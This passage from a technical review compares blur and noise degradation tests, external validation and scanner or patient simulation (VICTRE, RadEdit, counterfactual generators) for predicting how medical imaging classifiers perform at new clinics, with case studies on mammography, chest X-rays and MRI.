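External validation exposes a classifier to all five, though only as they occur at the clinics in the study. They often occur together. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) compared public chest X-ray collections with each other and public retinal collections with each other. The scanner, population and prevalence changed in both comparisons.

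### Acquisition: a software upgrade that tripled recalls

An acquisition shift can occur without a new scanner. The Aberdeen service had five mammography machines of the same make and model. Mia, a commercial AI product, achieved an AUC of 0.95 on 55,916 of the service's screening examinations from 2016 to 2019. At the threshold fixed before the study, however, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women for further tests, compared with the 5.0% the service had recalled.

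Mia's developer then calculated a higher threshold for this site. With that threshold, Mia's monthly recall rate was between 8.3% and 13.2% on the machines' original software, but between 23.8% and 38.6% after an upgrade. Four machines were upgraded on different dates, and each machine's rate jumped when it was upgraded, which is good evidence that the upgrade was the cause. Mia had not changed, and the first human reader's recall rate stayed in roughly the same range. Separate thresholds for the two software versions brought Mia's recall rate down to 13.0%, and Mia still flagged 91.4% of the cancers that screening had found.

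A blur or noise test would probably not have predicted this. The upgrade included several enhancements that could have altered the images, and these are unlikely to resemble added blur or noise. To simulate their effect, a tester would have needed to know what the manufacturer had changed, and nobody established which of the enhancements mattered.

Google's breast-screening AI had a similar problem with the same model of machine. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested it on mammograms from 115,973 women at five English services. The AI recalled 6.3% of women imaged on the older Hologic Lorad Selenia and 10.9% of those imaged on the newer Selenia Dimensions. The team then ran the AI at 12 London screening sites across two services, without affecting care. At first it recalled 11.3% of women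 at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After they adjusted the threshold, the AI's rates fell to 6.7% and 10.0%.

The AUC for individual breasts was 0.98 in both the historical data and the London trial. As in the tests by Islam and colleagues, the classifier still ranked patients well after a shift that made its threshold unsuitable.

Real images can also reveal effects opposite to those a degradation test looks for. *Influence of Mammography Acquisition Parameters on AI and Radiologist Interpretive Performance* (2025) examined 28,278 mammograms and seven properties of the machine or examination, including compression force and the size of the paddle that presses the breast. An increase of one standard deviation in X-ray exposure was associated with a 4.5-point drop in specificity for a combination of AI models, but no significant change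 for radiologists. Higher exposure normally reduces noise, so a test that only adds noise would miss this effect. The association does not prove that exposure caused the drop, because thicker and denser breasts need more of it.

Listing every relevant condition is also harder than naming the scanner models. *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare* reports at least nine Hologic software versions in one dataset of about 40,000 mammography studies, and any of them might process images differently.

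### Population: who comes to the clinic

A population shift changes the mix of patients. Castro and colleagues consider it the most manageable kind of shift in theory. If the training data include every type of patient the new clinic sees, and the model has learned the relationship between image and label correctly, its predictions remain valid when the mix changes. Castro and colleagues don't claim this for types of patient missing from the training data.

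Even a stable classifier can look better or worse relative to doctors when the mix of patients changes. In Kelly and colleagues' study, Google's AI recalled 7.1% of women on their first screening visit, compared with 11.8% for the first human reader. On later visits, the AI recalled about 6.4% and the reader about 4.5% (both figures calculated from the published totals). Readers can compare a returning woman's mammograms with her earlier ones, whereas the AI analyses only the four current images.

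About 14% of the women were on their first visit, and overall the AI recalled more women than the reader did. If recall rates for first and later visits stayed the same, the AI would recall fewer women than the reader in a programme where first visits made up more than about 30% of the total. A manufacturer's claim to match human readers therefore depends partly on who attends, and blurring returning women's mammograms can't test how the AI performs on first visits.

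Kelly and colleagues found no consistent disadvantage for any demographic group. The AI somewhat overestimated risk for Asian women and women in their fifties, mostly at thresholds outside the range the study used.

### Prevalence: the same pixels, a different meaning

Prevalence is the share of patients who have the disease. It determines how much a positive result means, even if the classifier and the images stay the same. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who really have the disease. For sensitivity *Se*, specificity *Sp* and prevalence π, it is:

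$$PPV = \frac{Se\,\pi}{Se\,\pi + (1-Sp)(1-\pi)}$$

Suppose a classifier has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and two clinics each use it on 1,000 patients.

| | Prevalence 10% | Prevalence 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 100 | 10 |
| Correctly flagged | 90 | 9 |
| Healthy patients wrongly flagged | 90 | 99 |
| All flagged patients | 180 | 108 |
| **Positive predictive value** | **50%** | **8.3%** |

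A doctor can expect half of the alarms to be real at the first clinic, but only one in twelve at the second. This difference does not come from any change in the images, so altering the images could not reproduce it.

Real hospitals can differ even more. Zech and colleagues trained a pneumonia model on NIH X-rays and set its threshold separately at each hospital to catch 95% of cases. Its PPV was 1.5% at the NIH and 40.1% at Mount Sinai, where pneumonia labels were far more common. The model was worse at ranking patients at Mount Sinai (AUC 0.695, against 0.750 at the NIH), although PPV alone would have suggested that it worked far better there.

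Developers can correct for a pure prevalence shift without collecting more images. Suppose a score of 50% means an even chance of disease at a clinic where prevalence is 10%. The odds of disease before the scan are 1 to 9 at that clinic and 1 to 99 at a clinic where prevalence is 1%. Because the odds before the scan are 11 times lower at the second clinic, a patient with the same score there has odds of 1 to 11 after the scan, or a probability of 8.3%.

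This calculation assumes that the disease looks the same in both places. A clinic with low prevalence may also see patients at an earlier stage of disease, which is harder to detect, so sensitivity would fall as well. Measuring that fall requires images from such patients.

### Annotation: what counts as disease

An annotation shift occurs when two clinics would label the same image differently. Such a shift partly explains the very high pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai. Zech and colleagues labelled those X-rays with software that read the radiologists' reports and counted an X-ray as positive if the radiologist explicitly mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. The labels for the NIH and Indiana images were stricter. When checked against 122 hand-labelled reports, the software also missed 7 of the 41 positive reports and wrongly marked 7 of the 81 negative ones as positive.

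A degradation test keeps the labels fixed, so it can't show whether they reflect one hospital's labeling habits. External validation can reveal differences in how clinics label cases, but only if one panel labels the cases from every clinic. Otherwise, those differences look like classifier error. Castro and colleagues see no general mathematical correction for such differences, which they call annotation shift, and say that researchers may have to relabel some of the data.

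### Disease appearance: published cases and ordinary ones

The same diagnosis can look different in different groups of patients. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, used two datasets to study networks of a kind that many groups built early in the pandemic. The 408 COVID-19 X-rays in one dataset came mainly from figures in scientific publications, which probably favoured patients with visible lung disease. The other dataset came from hospitals around Valencia, Spain, and its COVID-19 label required only a positive laboratory test, so some of those patients may have had normal-looking lungs. Adding blur or noise to images from the first dataset cannot reproduce this difference between patients.

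Networks trained on the first dataset lost half of their predictive performance on the second. To test whether the difference in patients explained the loss, DeGrave and colleagues counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. The loss remained, so most of it probably had another cause.

Treatment can also change how a disease appears. Zech and colleagues note that many NIH X-rays of a collapsed lung also show the chest drain that doctors insert to treat it. A network could learn to recognise the drains, which are easier to see than the collapse, and miss patients who have not yet been treated and most need the diagnosis. The researchers raised this as a risk but did not measure it.

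### Why a shortcut can survive every blur test

A network that relies on drains has learned a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names shortcut learning as a major reason a review one year into the pandemic found so few clinically usable imaging models. The paper adds that collecting more data does not necessarily solve the problem.

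The shortcuts in the COVID-19 networks included the markers labeling the left or right side of the body, because their style differed between the sources of positive and negative images. When DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, the predicted odds of COVID-19 shifted toward the class the new marker came from. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. Moving the collarbone area to the top edge of an X-ray also raised the predicted odds, because patients' positions differed between the datasets.

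A degradation test cannot detect such a shortcut if the feature stays readable after the alteration. Let *h*(*x*) be the shortcut feature in image *x*, and suppose that the classifier *f* uses nothing else, so that *f*(*x*) = *g*(*h*(*x*)). If an operator *T* leaves the feature readable at every severity *s* in the tested range, then:

$$f(T_s(x)) = g(h(T_s(x))) = g(h(x)) = f(x)$$

A side marker is usually large and high in contrast, so a blur strong enough to hide fine lung detail will often leave it readable. A classifier that relies on the marker then gives the same answer before and after the blur, and its measured fall in performance is zero. It can therefore look more robust than a classifier that examines the lungs.

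An extreme example is a classifier that recognises only the hospital. On the pooled Mount Sinai and NIH images, it would keep its AUC of 0.861 under any blur that left the hospital recognisable. At a single new clinic, it could not tell patients apart, so its AUC would be 0.5.

Trained networks can come close to this. Zech and colleagues deliberately unbalanced the training data for one model so that pneumonia prevalence was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH. That model scored 0.899 on held-out images from those two hospitals but 0.641 on images from Indiana. A model trained on balanced data scored 0.739 on the held-out images and 0.732 in Indiana. A developer with data from only Mount Sinai and the NIH would probably have chosen the unbalanced model, which did worse in Indiana.

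Supporters of synthetic tests can reply that a tester could add an operator that covers or swaps the markers, as DeGrave and colleagues did. This works for a known shortcut and is much cheaper than recruiting another clinic. But Zech and colleagues divided each X-ray into 49 regions and found that an average of about 36 were each enough to identify the NIH as the source with at least 95% certainty. Covering the corner that contains the marker would leave most of those regions visible.

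Blur tests can reveal that a classifier uses image quality as a shortcut. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that look for specific shortcuts in COVID-19 datasets. The networks detected differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative images in COVIDx, which computer scientists had assembled, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated. If a classifier associated blur with COVID-19, blurring the images would change its answers. A dataset without these differences in image quality may still contain other shortcuts, such as markers or positioning.

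### Liver fibrosis on an unseen scanner

Pritha, Wang and Hu (2026) show in *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift* that testing on an unseen scanner can expose an error that ordinary testing misses. They examined software that grades liver scarring on MRI, using 460 examinations from a Philips Ingenia, a Siemens Skyra and a Siemens Aera. Cirrhosis, the most severe stage, accounted for 38% of the examinations from the Ingenia, 61% from the Skyra and 52% from the Aera.

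The researchers compared a deep neural network with a random forest, an older method that combines many decision trees. The random forest used 198 measurements of the liver's shape and texture. They scored both models by the C index, the probability that a model ranks the sicker of two patients from the same scanner higher. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | Trained on all three scanners | Tested scanner left out of training |
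|---|---|---|
| Deep network | 0.750 | 0.646 |
| Random forest | 0.723 | 0.561 |

When the training data included all three scanners, the small difference between the models could easily have been due to chance. On unseen scanners, both did much worse, and the network clearly outperformed the forest. A developer who had tested only on scanners used in training would have had no good reason to prefer the network.

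The audit also uncovered a programming error. For some image orientations, the software cropped the scan outside the liver and recorded most of the forest's measurements as zero. This affected 115 of the 460 examinations. On the Ingenia and the Skyra, 74 of the 93 affected patients had cirrhosis, so the forest could learn to associate these zeros with cirrhosis. On the Aera, none of the 22 affected patients had cirrhosis.

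The forest's AUC for cirrhosis on the Aera was 0.726 when training included that scanner, which looked respectable. When training left the Aera out, the AUC fell to 0.171, far worse than guessing, which led the researchers to the error. After they fixed it, the AUC was 0.568 with the Aera in training and 0.519 without it. A degradation test would probably have missed the problem, because an empty crop stays empty after blurring and the affected examinations would therefore have looked almost perfectly robust.

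Pritha and colleagues also trained the deep network on images with random gamma changes, blur, noise and uneven brightness. Its C index on unseen scanners was 0.609, compared with 0.646 without these changes. The drop may be due to chance, but there was no sign of a benefit. The default cut-off also transferred badly, as the network's accuracy for cirrhosis on each unseen scanner was the same as that of declaring every patient free of it.

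The evidence comes from one dataset with three scanners. The Aera scanner supplied 73 examinations, only five of them from patients without substantial scarring, and the team had used its examinations to check the models during development. The absolute scores are therefore less certain than the discovery of the cropping error.

The same paper also warns against treating all hospital information in a model as a shortcut. In a second experiment, a classifier built on Phikon, a network trained on tissue slides, detected tumours at unseen hospitals with an average AUC of 0.977. Phikon's output also identified the hospital almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.999. A model can contain information about the hospital without depending on it, and testing at a new hospital helps to show whether it does.

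### Where real images fall short

#### Few clinics and small subgroups

External studies usually include few clinics, and more patients from the same clinics do not make up for that. If a device passes at *k* clinics chosen at random, the share of all clinics where it would fail could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as:

$$1 - 0.05^{1/k}$$

If a classifier passes at three clinics, that result is compatible with it failing at up to 63% of all clinics. Passing at ten lowers the limit to 26%, and lowering it to 5% requires passing at 59. The calculation is optimistic because clinics that volunteer for research are not a random sample and may have better equipment and records than the rest. The calculation also treats clinics as having nothing in common. Shared scanners and protocols give a developer some reason to expect similar results elsewhere, but that reason comes from knowledge of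 the equipment, not the number of clinics.

Even very large studies can have too few patients in some subgroups. Among the 115,973 women in the Google study, 1,132 were of mixed ethnicity, and only 21 of them counted as having cancer. The AI's sensitivity in this group was 4.8 points lower than the first reader's, a difference of one cancer. The study could not rule out a true difference of 16 points, so the AI did not meet the 5-point margin for this group. Kelly and colleagues estimate that a firm answer needs 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers per subgroup, or about 10,000 to 15,000 examinations. Degradation tests cannot fill this gap either, because altering existing images does not add patients.

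#### Tangled causes

When performance changes at a new clinic, the cause is often unclear. The Google team set its thresholds on images from about 2016 and deployed the AI in 2023. In between, the services introduced newer machines and the human readers began to recall fewer healthy women. The share of women with cancer was also higher in the second part of the trial than in the first. The researchers could see that the original threshold was wrong but could not say how much each change had contributed. Without knowing the cause, a developer may not know whether to adjust the threshold, retrain the model or leave it alone.

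Scanning the same specimen on several machines separates the scanner's effects on the image from differences between patients. This is practical for glass slides of tissue because rescanning doesn't harm them. In *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models*, Hou and Huang (2026) used 48 slides, each digitised on five scanners. They point out that rescanning finished slides doesn't test differences in how laboratories cut and stain the tissue. For X-rays and CT, repeating the scan on several machines would expose patients to more radiation.

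#### Selected patients and shortcuts that travel

Real images can be unrepresentative. Castro and colleagues warn that excluding noisy or poorly exposed scans has much the same effect as an acquisition shift, because the remaining images look better than those the clinic normally produces. Kelly and colleagues excluded poor-quality mammograms and women without follow-up, and acknowledge that the follow-up rule may have removed some underserved women. In the Aberdeen trial, the AI did not read 10.4% of the examinations it received because of its own exclusion criteria. An external study with strict exclusions can therefore be weaker evidence of performance on poor images than a well-designed blur test.

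A shortcut can also work at the new clinic. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks in both of their datasets could identify a patient's sex and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back. If more men than women have COVID-19 at both hospitals, a network could score well at both by recognising men. The researchers conclude that external testing alone is not enough and that developers should also examine which parts of the image a model uses.

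#### Scanners that do not exist yet

A large external study can only sample equipment already in use. In *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, Sharma and Ng (2023) evaluated Mia on 275,900 mammograms and concluded that it had potential across different screening programmes, equipment and countries. Mia's high AUC in Aberdeen is consistent with that conclusion, but the preset threshold did not suit the site, and even the first local threshold failed after the software upgrade.

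Testing on images from more clinics would have improved the chance of finding the first problem before deployment, but it could not have revealed the second unless one of those clinics already had the new software. Clinics can check recall rates after every upgrade, but some patients will have received poor results before anyone notices. Advocates of simulated scanners hope to find such problems before the equipment reaches a clinic.

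## The case for simulating scanners and patients instead

Supporters of simulation agree with degradation testers that a controlled test can expose a weakness before it harms patients. But they object to degradation operators because these alter a finished image, whereas a new scanner or a different kind of patient changes how the image forms. A simulator changes the modeled scanner or patient and then computes the resulting image.

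Physical simulators build a digital patient and calculate how a scanner would image it. Generative simulators are neural networks that learn from real images what a scanner or disease looks like, and then alter other images to match. Sizikova, Saharkhiz and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge-based in silico models and dataset for the comparative evaluation of mammography*, describe a physical simulator with two functions:

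$$r = I(D(x),\ y)$$

*D* turns a list of patient characteristics *x*, such as breast density, into a three-dimensional body part, and *I* turns that body part and the scanner settings *y* into an image *r*. A degradation test can alter only *r*, but a simulator can also alter *x*, so it can test some differences between patients that blurring an image can't reproduce.

In a talk transcribed in Innolitics' *FDA Grand Rounds on Synthetic Data* (2024), Elena Sizikova of the FDA described a simulator that shows the same lesion on lighter or darker skin, with or without hair. Software that outlines lesions did worse on darker skin and on images with hair. Real collections contain few patients with dark skin, and none shows the same lesion on two skin colours.

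### X-raying a digital breast

Sizikova and colleagues, who work at the FDA, produced M-SYNTH, a collection of about 45,000 simulated mammograms from 1,200 digital breasts. They used the agency's open-source VICTRE toolkit (Virtual Imaging Clinical Trial for Regulatory Evaluation), which works in five steps:

1. **Build the breast.** Software fills a breast-shaped volume with randomly arranged fat, glandular tissue, ducts, blood vessels and ligaments. M-SYNTH has 300 breasts at each of four densities, from fatty to extremely dense. Dense breasts have more glandular tissue, which can hide a mass.
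2. **Compress it.** Engineering software flattens the breast to between 3.5 and 6 cm, as a mammography machine would.
3. **Insert a mass.** Half of the cases receive one mass with spiky edges, at a site where cancers commonly start.
4. **Send X-rays through.** A Monte Carlo program follows photons one at a time. Physics gives the probability that each photon is absorbed, scatters or passes through, and random numbers decide what happens.
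5. **Record the image.** A model of a Siemens detector converts the arriving photons into pixel values and adds electronic noise.

The tester sets the radiation dose by choosing how many photons to simulate. For a fatty breast, this is about 22 billion at the recommended dose and 4.4 billion at 20% of that dose. The simulation then produces photon noise, including the greater noise behind thick or dense tissue, without a separate noise operator.

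Sizikova and colleagues trained a network to detect masses and varied one property at a time.

| Property | Values | Effect on AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Mass radius | 5, 7 and 9 mm | Higher for larger masses |
| Mass density, relative to glandular tissue | 1.0, 1.06 and 1.1 | Higher for denser masses |
| Breast density | Four levels | Usually highest in fatty breasts and lowest in extremely dense ones |
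| Radiation dose | 20% to 100% of the recommended dose | Little change |

The network also did worse on breasts with densities unlike those in its training data. It would be hard to isolate the effect of density using a hospital archive, because women with dense breasts also differ from other women in age and in the cancers they have.

The dose result is harder to interpret. Sizikova and colleagues report a drop in performance at lower doses in their abstract but a minimal effect in their results section. The design may have hidden a real effect. The network took images of only 224 by 224 pixels, and averaging a mammogram down to that size would remove most of the noise that is independent between pixels. Each test set also had only 50 images, so an AUC near 0.95 would have a standard error of about 0.03. The result is poor evidence that mammography classifiers tolerate low doses.

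Most of these trends are what a radiologist would expect, which is a reasonable first check on the simulator. In a harder check, Sizikova and colleagues trained a network on 410 real mammograms and tested it on M-SYNTH, where they found similar trends but lower AUCs overall. In the talk, Sizikova said that a detector trained on real cases did not give the same result on synthetic breast images as on real ones, and that the two kinds of image were "clearly distinct". M-SYNTH can therefore suggest which patients will be difficult for a classifier, but its scores are not estimates of clinical performance.

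### VICTRE against a trial with real patients

The original VICTRE study compared two scanning methods rather than testing a classifier. *Evaluation of Digital Breast Tomosynthesis as Replacement of Full-Field Digital Mammography* (Badano, Graff and colleagues, 2018) simulated 2,986 women to repeat a manufacturer's trial of tomosynthesis, which combines X-rays from several angles into a three-dimensional image. The real trial had 326 women and 31 radiologists and took about four years, while the simulated one took 1.75 years and about a third of the resources. The table shows how much tomosynthesis raised AUC over ordinary mammography.

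| Lesions | Simulated trial | Real trial |
|---|---|---|
| All | +0.059 | +0.043 |
| Masses | +0.090 | +0.065 |
| Microcalcifications | +0.027 | −0.047 |

The overall results agree well, and Badano and colleagues conclude that simulated data would have led to a similar regulatory decision. For microcalcifications, however, the simulation and the trial favored different methods. The trial's figure is imprecise because it had only 29 calcified lesions, and it is compatible with no difference between the methods. Even so, the gap between the simulated and real figures is about 2.3 times its standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

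Badano and colleagues suggest that the simulated calcifications may have looked too sharp because virtual patients never move. If patient motion matters, leaving it out favoured the new scanner for calcifications, the finding that motion hides most easily. The real trial also counted any lesion with some calcification, whereas VICTRE used one fixed cluster.

The team had adjusted the lesions until ordinary mammography performed about as well as in published studies, so agreement on that figure would be little evidence of the simulator's accuracy. They did not analyse tomosynthesis during this tuning, so the predicted gain is a fairer test.

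VICTRE also replaced the radiologists with a mathematical reader. According to *In silico imaging clinical trials*, that reader knew the target's shape and location in advance, and the shape never varied. A radiologist or a commercial classifier has to search the whole breast for a lesion of unknown shape. VICTRE's success at comparing two scanners is therefore weak evidence that a neural network would respond to simulated mammograms as it does to real ones.

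#### Missing diseases and secret software

Physical simulators contain only the diseases that someone has modelled. About 15% of the lesions in the real trial were distortions or asymmetries of the breast tissue, and VICTRE had neither. M-SYNTH varied the size and density of its masses but left out calcifications. Its successor, *T-SYNTH* (Wiedeman, Sarmakeeva and colleagues, 2025), pairs mammograms with tomosynthesis images but also has only masses. A classifier could do well on both collections and still miss cancers that appear as calcifications.

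Simulated scanners also process images differently from real ones. Siemens keeps its reconstruction software secret, so Badano and colleagues used a standard method with a smoothing filter that gave a visually reasonable balance of sharpness and noise. Wiedeman and colleagues attribute much of the difference between their simulated images and real ones to reconstruction and later processing, which affect sharpness, contrast and background brightness.

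This weakness matters for equipment that no clinic has yet, which is the case external validation handles worst. A software upgrade to existing machines roughly tripled the recall rate of the Aberdeen breast-screening AI. A simulator with accurate X-ray physics but a substitute for the manufacturer's processing would probably not have predicted that increase. A manufacturer could address this weakness by running its new software on simulated raw data before release, which would be a much stronger test than an outside laboratory can perform.

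### Calculating a new MRI contrast from scan settings

MRI allows a compromise between a fully digital patient and a pixel operator, because an equation predicts how bright each tissue will look at given scan settings. In 2024, researchers in Germany used this to simulate FLAIR scans, which suppress the signal from the fluid around the brain so that the lesions of multiple sclerosis stand out. Hospitals choose different values for two timing settings, the inversion time *TI* and the echo time *TE*. In simplified form, the signal from a tissue is:

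$$S = \rho\left(1 - 2e^{-TI/T_1} + e^{-TR/T_1}\right)e^{-TE/T_2}$$

Here ρ is the density of hydrogen nuclei, *TR* is the time between repetitions of the measurement, and *T*₁ and *T*₂ describe how quickly the tissue's signal recovers and fades.

If *T*₂ is 75 ms in healthy white matter and 150 ms in a lesion (invented but plausible values), the last factor multiplies the lesion's brightness relative to white matter by 2.5 at an echo time of 140 ms, but by only 1.7 at 80 ms. Lesions therefore stand out less from white matter at a hospital that uses a shorter echo time.

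When an MRI scanner's settings change, two tissues that looked equally grey can appear as different greys, because their *T*₁ and *T*₂ differ. A brightness, contrast or gamma operator cannot reproduce this properly, because it gives every pixel of the same value the same new value.

The German team started from real scans. Their software estimated how much of each pixel was white matter, grey matter, fluid or lesion, as well as *T*₁ and *T*₂ for each tissue. It stored whatever the equation did not account for, such as noise, as a texture map. It then recalculated the tissue signals at new settings and put the texture back. The simulated image keeps the patient's real anatomy and lesions, and the severity of the change is measured in milliseconds, so a hospital can compare it with its own protocol.

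To check the method, the team scanned ten healthy volunteers at five combinations of *TE* and *TI*. They simulated the four extreme combinations from the middle one and compared the results with the real scans. The images looked alike, but the signal in white matter was off by as much as 19%. An error of about 19 ms in the estimate of *T*₂ could explain this. Few simulators have been checked this directly, against scans of the same people at the simulated settings. But scans of healthy volunteers could not show whether simulated lesions have the right brightness, which the stress test depends on.

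The team then tested two lesion-outlining networks on images simulated at 49 combinations of two scanner settings. Echo time mattered most, and both networks did worst at short echo times, where lesions are hard to distinguish from white matter. Performance changed so smoothly that a quadratic function of the two settings explained at least 98% of its variation. A developer could therefore test fewer combinations and still estimate which settings are safe. Some of the extreme combinations may never be used in a hospital, so a drop in performance there matters less than one near a common protocol.

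### Removing a disease with RadEdit

Generative simulators need no equation for the scanner or the disease. *RadEdit* (Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues, 2023) trained a diffusion model on 487,680 chest X-rays. A diffusion model learns to remove noise added to real images. Once trained, it can turn noise into a new image that fits a written description.

RadEdit uses this ability to change one region of an existing X-ray. The tester marks an area to edit and, where needed, an area to keep. The software adds noise to the X-ray in steps and records what it needs to reverse them. It then removes the noise step by step, using a prompt such as "No acute cardiopulmonary process" to guide the area to edit. After each step, it restores the area to keep. The rest of the image can change slightly, which avoids a visible seam.

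A classifier that relies on a side marker can pass a blur test, but it fails when RadEdit removes the disease from an X-ray and leaves the marker. Pérez-García and colleagues trained a COVID-19 classifier on positive X-rays from Spain and negative ones from a different source, and it was 99.1% accurate on held-out images from the same sources. They then used RadEdit to remove the signs of COVID-19 from the Spanish images, and accuracy on the 2,774 edited images was 5.5%. The classifier still labelled nearly all of them positive, presumably because it was detecting their source.

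A second experiment tested whether a network might detect the chest drain instead of the collapsed lung, a danger Zech and colleagues had raised but not measured. Only 16 images in the real test set showed a drain without a collapse. RadEdit produced 628 such images by removing the collapse and keeping the drain. Accuracy fell from 93.3% on the real test set to 17.9% on the edited images.

#### Did the classifier fail, or the edit?

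A classifier might also fail because the editing left traces of disease or introduced strange textures. To check for this, Pérez-García and colleagues trained a second classifier for each task on data less prone to the shortcut. The second COVID-19 classifier scored 74.4% on the real test set and 76.0% on the edited images, so the edits did not seem to impair its performance. The second pneumothorax classifier fell from 93.7% to 81.7%. Remaining reliance on drains and imperfect edits may each explain some of that fall, and the experiment can't separate them. Neither is nearly enough to explain the first classifier's fall to 17.9%.

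Bad edits can make a network look weaker than it is. RadEdit added fluid to images of healthy lungs and measured how well a network outlined the lungs, using the original outlines as the reference standard. The overlap score fell by 1.6 points with RadEdit's edits. It fell by 16.6 points with edits from LANCE, an earlier method guided by text alone, because LANCE had moved the edges of the lungs. A developer who used LANCE would have blamed the network for an error in the test. LANCE also tended to erase the chest drain when it removed a collapsed lung, since the two usually appear together in the training images.

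Pérez-García and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out unwanted changes and that better measures of edit quality are needed. RadEdit also requires someone to suspect the shortcut first, because a tester who has never thought about chest drains will not mark one as an area to keep.

### Changing the scanner in an existing image

Stammel and colleagues change a whole image instead of a marked region. Their causal generative model has an encoder, which summarises an image as a set of hidden variables *z*, and a decoder *g*, which rebuilds an image from them. Both also receive the scanner label *s*. To make a counterfactual image, the model infers *z* from the real image *x*, replaces the scanner label with a new one, *s*′, and decodes again:

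$$z \sim q(z \mid x, s), \qquad x' = g(z, s')$$

If training has worked as intended, *z* describes the patient's anatomy and *s* describes how the scanner affects the image's appearance. The new image then shows the same patient as the other scanner would have, including differences in processing that nobody has written down as a formula. Capturing those differences is the method's main advantage over physical simulation.

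The drawback is that the generator must be trained on images from the target scanner. Stammel and colleagues trained each generator on images from every scanner in the experiment, including those whose images the classifier would later process. The images needed scanner labels but no diagnoses, so a developer could use a hospital's archive without paying radiologists to label it. No such archive exists for a machine that no hospital has installed. In Aberdeen, the service would have had to collect images from the upgraded machines before it could train a generator, and by then the AI's recall rate would already have jumped.

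The method also depends on a causal graph, a diagram of which factors influence which. Stammel and colleagues assumed that the scanner and, for chest X-rays, the patient's recorded sex each affect the image and have no causal connection with each other. Disease is not a separate factor in the graph, even though pneumonia was present in about 6% of their test X-rays from one manufacturer and 2% of those from the other.

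If the training images have a similar imbalance, the generator could learn that faint signs of pneumonia are part of how the first manufacturer's images look. Switching the scanner would then also make the patient look slightly sicker, and the test would wrongly attribute the resulting change in the classifier's score to the scanner. The researchers similarly warn that changing recorded sex may alter other features that happen to differ between men and women in the data. They have not yet had radiologists check the images, which would be the most direct way to find out whether disease appeared or vanished. They did compare the results with real images from the target scanners, and in mammography the tests on generated images underestimated some of the real drops in performance.

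Wiedeman and colleagues add a more basic objection to models that learn only from images. An ordinary mammogram flattens a three-dimensional breast, so different arrangements of tissue can produce the same picture. A network trained on such pictures is not given the lost information, so it could not reliably show what a tomosynthesis scan of the same woman would reveal, though it could plausibly learn how another mammography machine adjusts contrast.

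Images from generative models can still be more useful than physically simulated ones for some purposes. Wiedeman and colleagues found that a diffusion model adapted with only 16 real lesions improved the training of a lesion detector more than T-SYNTH's simulated images did. Without that adaptation, the diffusion model helped less than T-SYNTH. But images that help train a detector may not be accurate enough to test one.

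### Validating a simulator for a stated use

A simulator's validity depends on what it is used for. Pathmanathan, Aycock and colleagues (2024), in *Credibility assessment of in silico clinical trials for medical devices*, start from the question the simulation has to answer and the consequences of a wrong answer. They recommend checking each component separately as well as the final result, because errors in the components can cancel out and leave the final result correct. In VICTRE, for example, the overall result matched the real trial even though the result for microcalcifications did not.

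Suppose a developer wants to predict how far a classifier's sensitivity will fall when clinics replace scanner A with scanner B. The evidence could include the following checks.

| What to check | How | Error it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner | Image one test object on the real and simulated scanner B, and compare sharpness and noise | Missing image processing |
| Patients | Compare the range of simulated anatomy and lesions with that in real patients | Too few kinds of disease |
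| Altered images | Ask radiologists to read the original and altered images without knowing which is which | Findings added or erased |
| Prediction | Compare the simulated fall with the fall on real images from scanner B | Realistic images that mislead the classifier |

The last check needs several classifiers, and it must measure how far each one's performance drops as well as how they rank. Suppose three classifiers lose 2, 4 and 6 points of sensitivity in simulation but 4, 8 and 12 points on the real scanner. The simulated and real losses have a correlation of 1, but if the largest loss allowed is 5 points, the second classifier passes in simulation and fails on the real scanner. That simulator is good enough for choosing between models during development, but not for deciding whether one is safe to sell.

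To validate a simulator of scanner B, the developer needs real images from scanner B, which the simulator was meant to replace. One solution is to validate the simulator on existing scanners, leaving each one out of its development in turn, and then apply it to the new scanner. How far to trust the new prediction depends on how closely the new scanner resembles the old ones. Physical simulators have an advantage here because the same laws of physics apply to old and new scanners. There is no comparable reason to expect a generative model to be accurate for a scanner outside its training data.

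Physical simulators also have an established validation framework. The FDA's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023) explains how to match the amount of evidence to the risk of relying on a model. It covers models based on physics or known mechanisms. According to MedTech Intelligence's *FDA Publishes Final Guidance on Assessing Credibility of CM&S in Device Submissions*, it does not apply to standalone machine-learning models, so the developer of a purely generative simulator has to justify a validation plan without it.

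The evidence required also depends on whether the simulator is meant to find weaknesses or rule them out. Pathmanathan and colleagues suggest that a simulated group with too little variation might help in designing a trial but not in replacing one. They also suggest that some unrealistic extremes may be acceptable in a safety test. A developer who uses a simulator to look for weaknesses can confirm each one on a few real images. The 16 real X-rays with a drain but no collapsed lung were too few to measure accuracy precisely, but would be enough to check whether a classifier that fails on 82% of the edited images also fails on most real ones.

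## Whether passing predicts performance at a new clinic

The result of a blur test is a prediction about how a classifier will perform on a new scanner, and it has to be checked against real images from that scanner. Few medical studies have tested the same classifiers on both artificially degraded images and images from another clinic. Those that have report mixed results, partly because "predict" can mean several things.

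### Direction, size and ranking

A degradation test could predict whether a classifier will perform better or worse at a new clinic, by how much, or which of several classifiers' performance will drop least. The table shows invented changes in sensitivity for three classifiers, in percentage points.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B | Classifier C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real change at the new clinic | −2 | −5 | −8 |
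| Change in a blur test | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| Change in a noise test | −7 | −5 | −3 |

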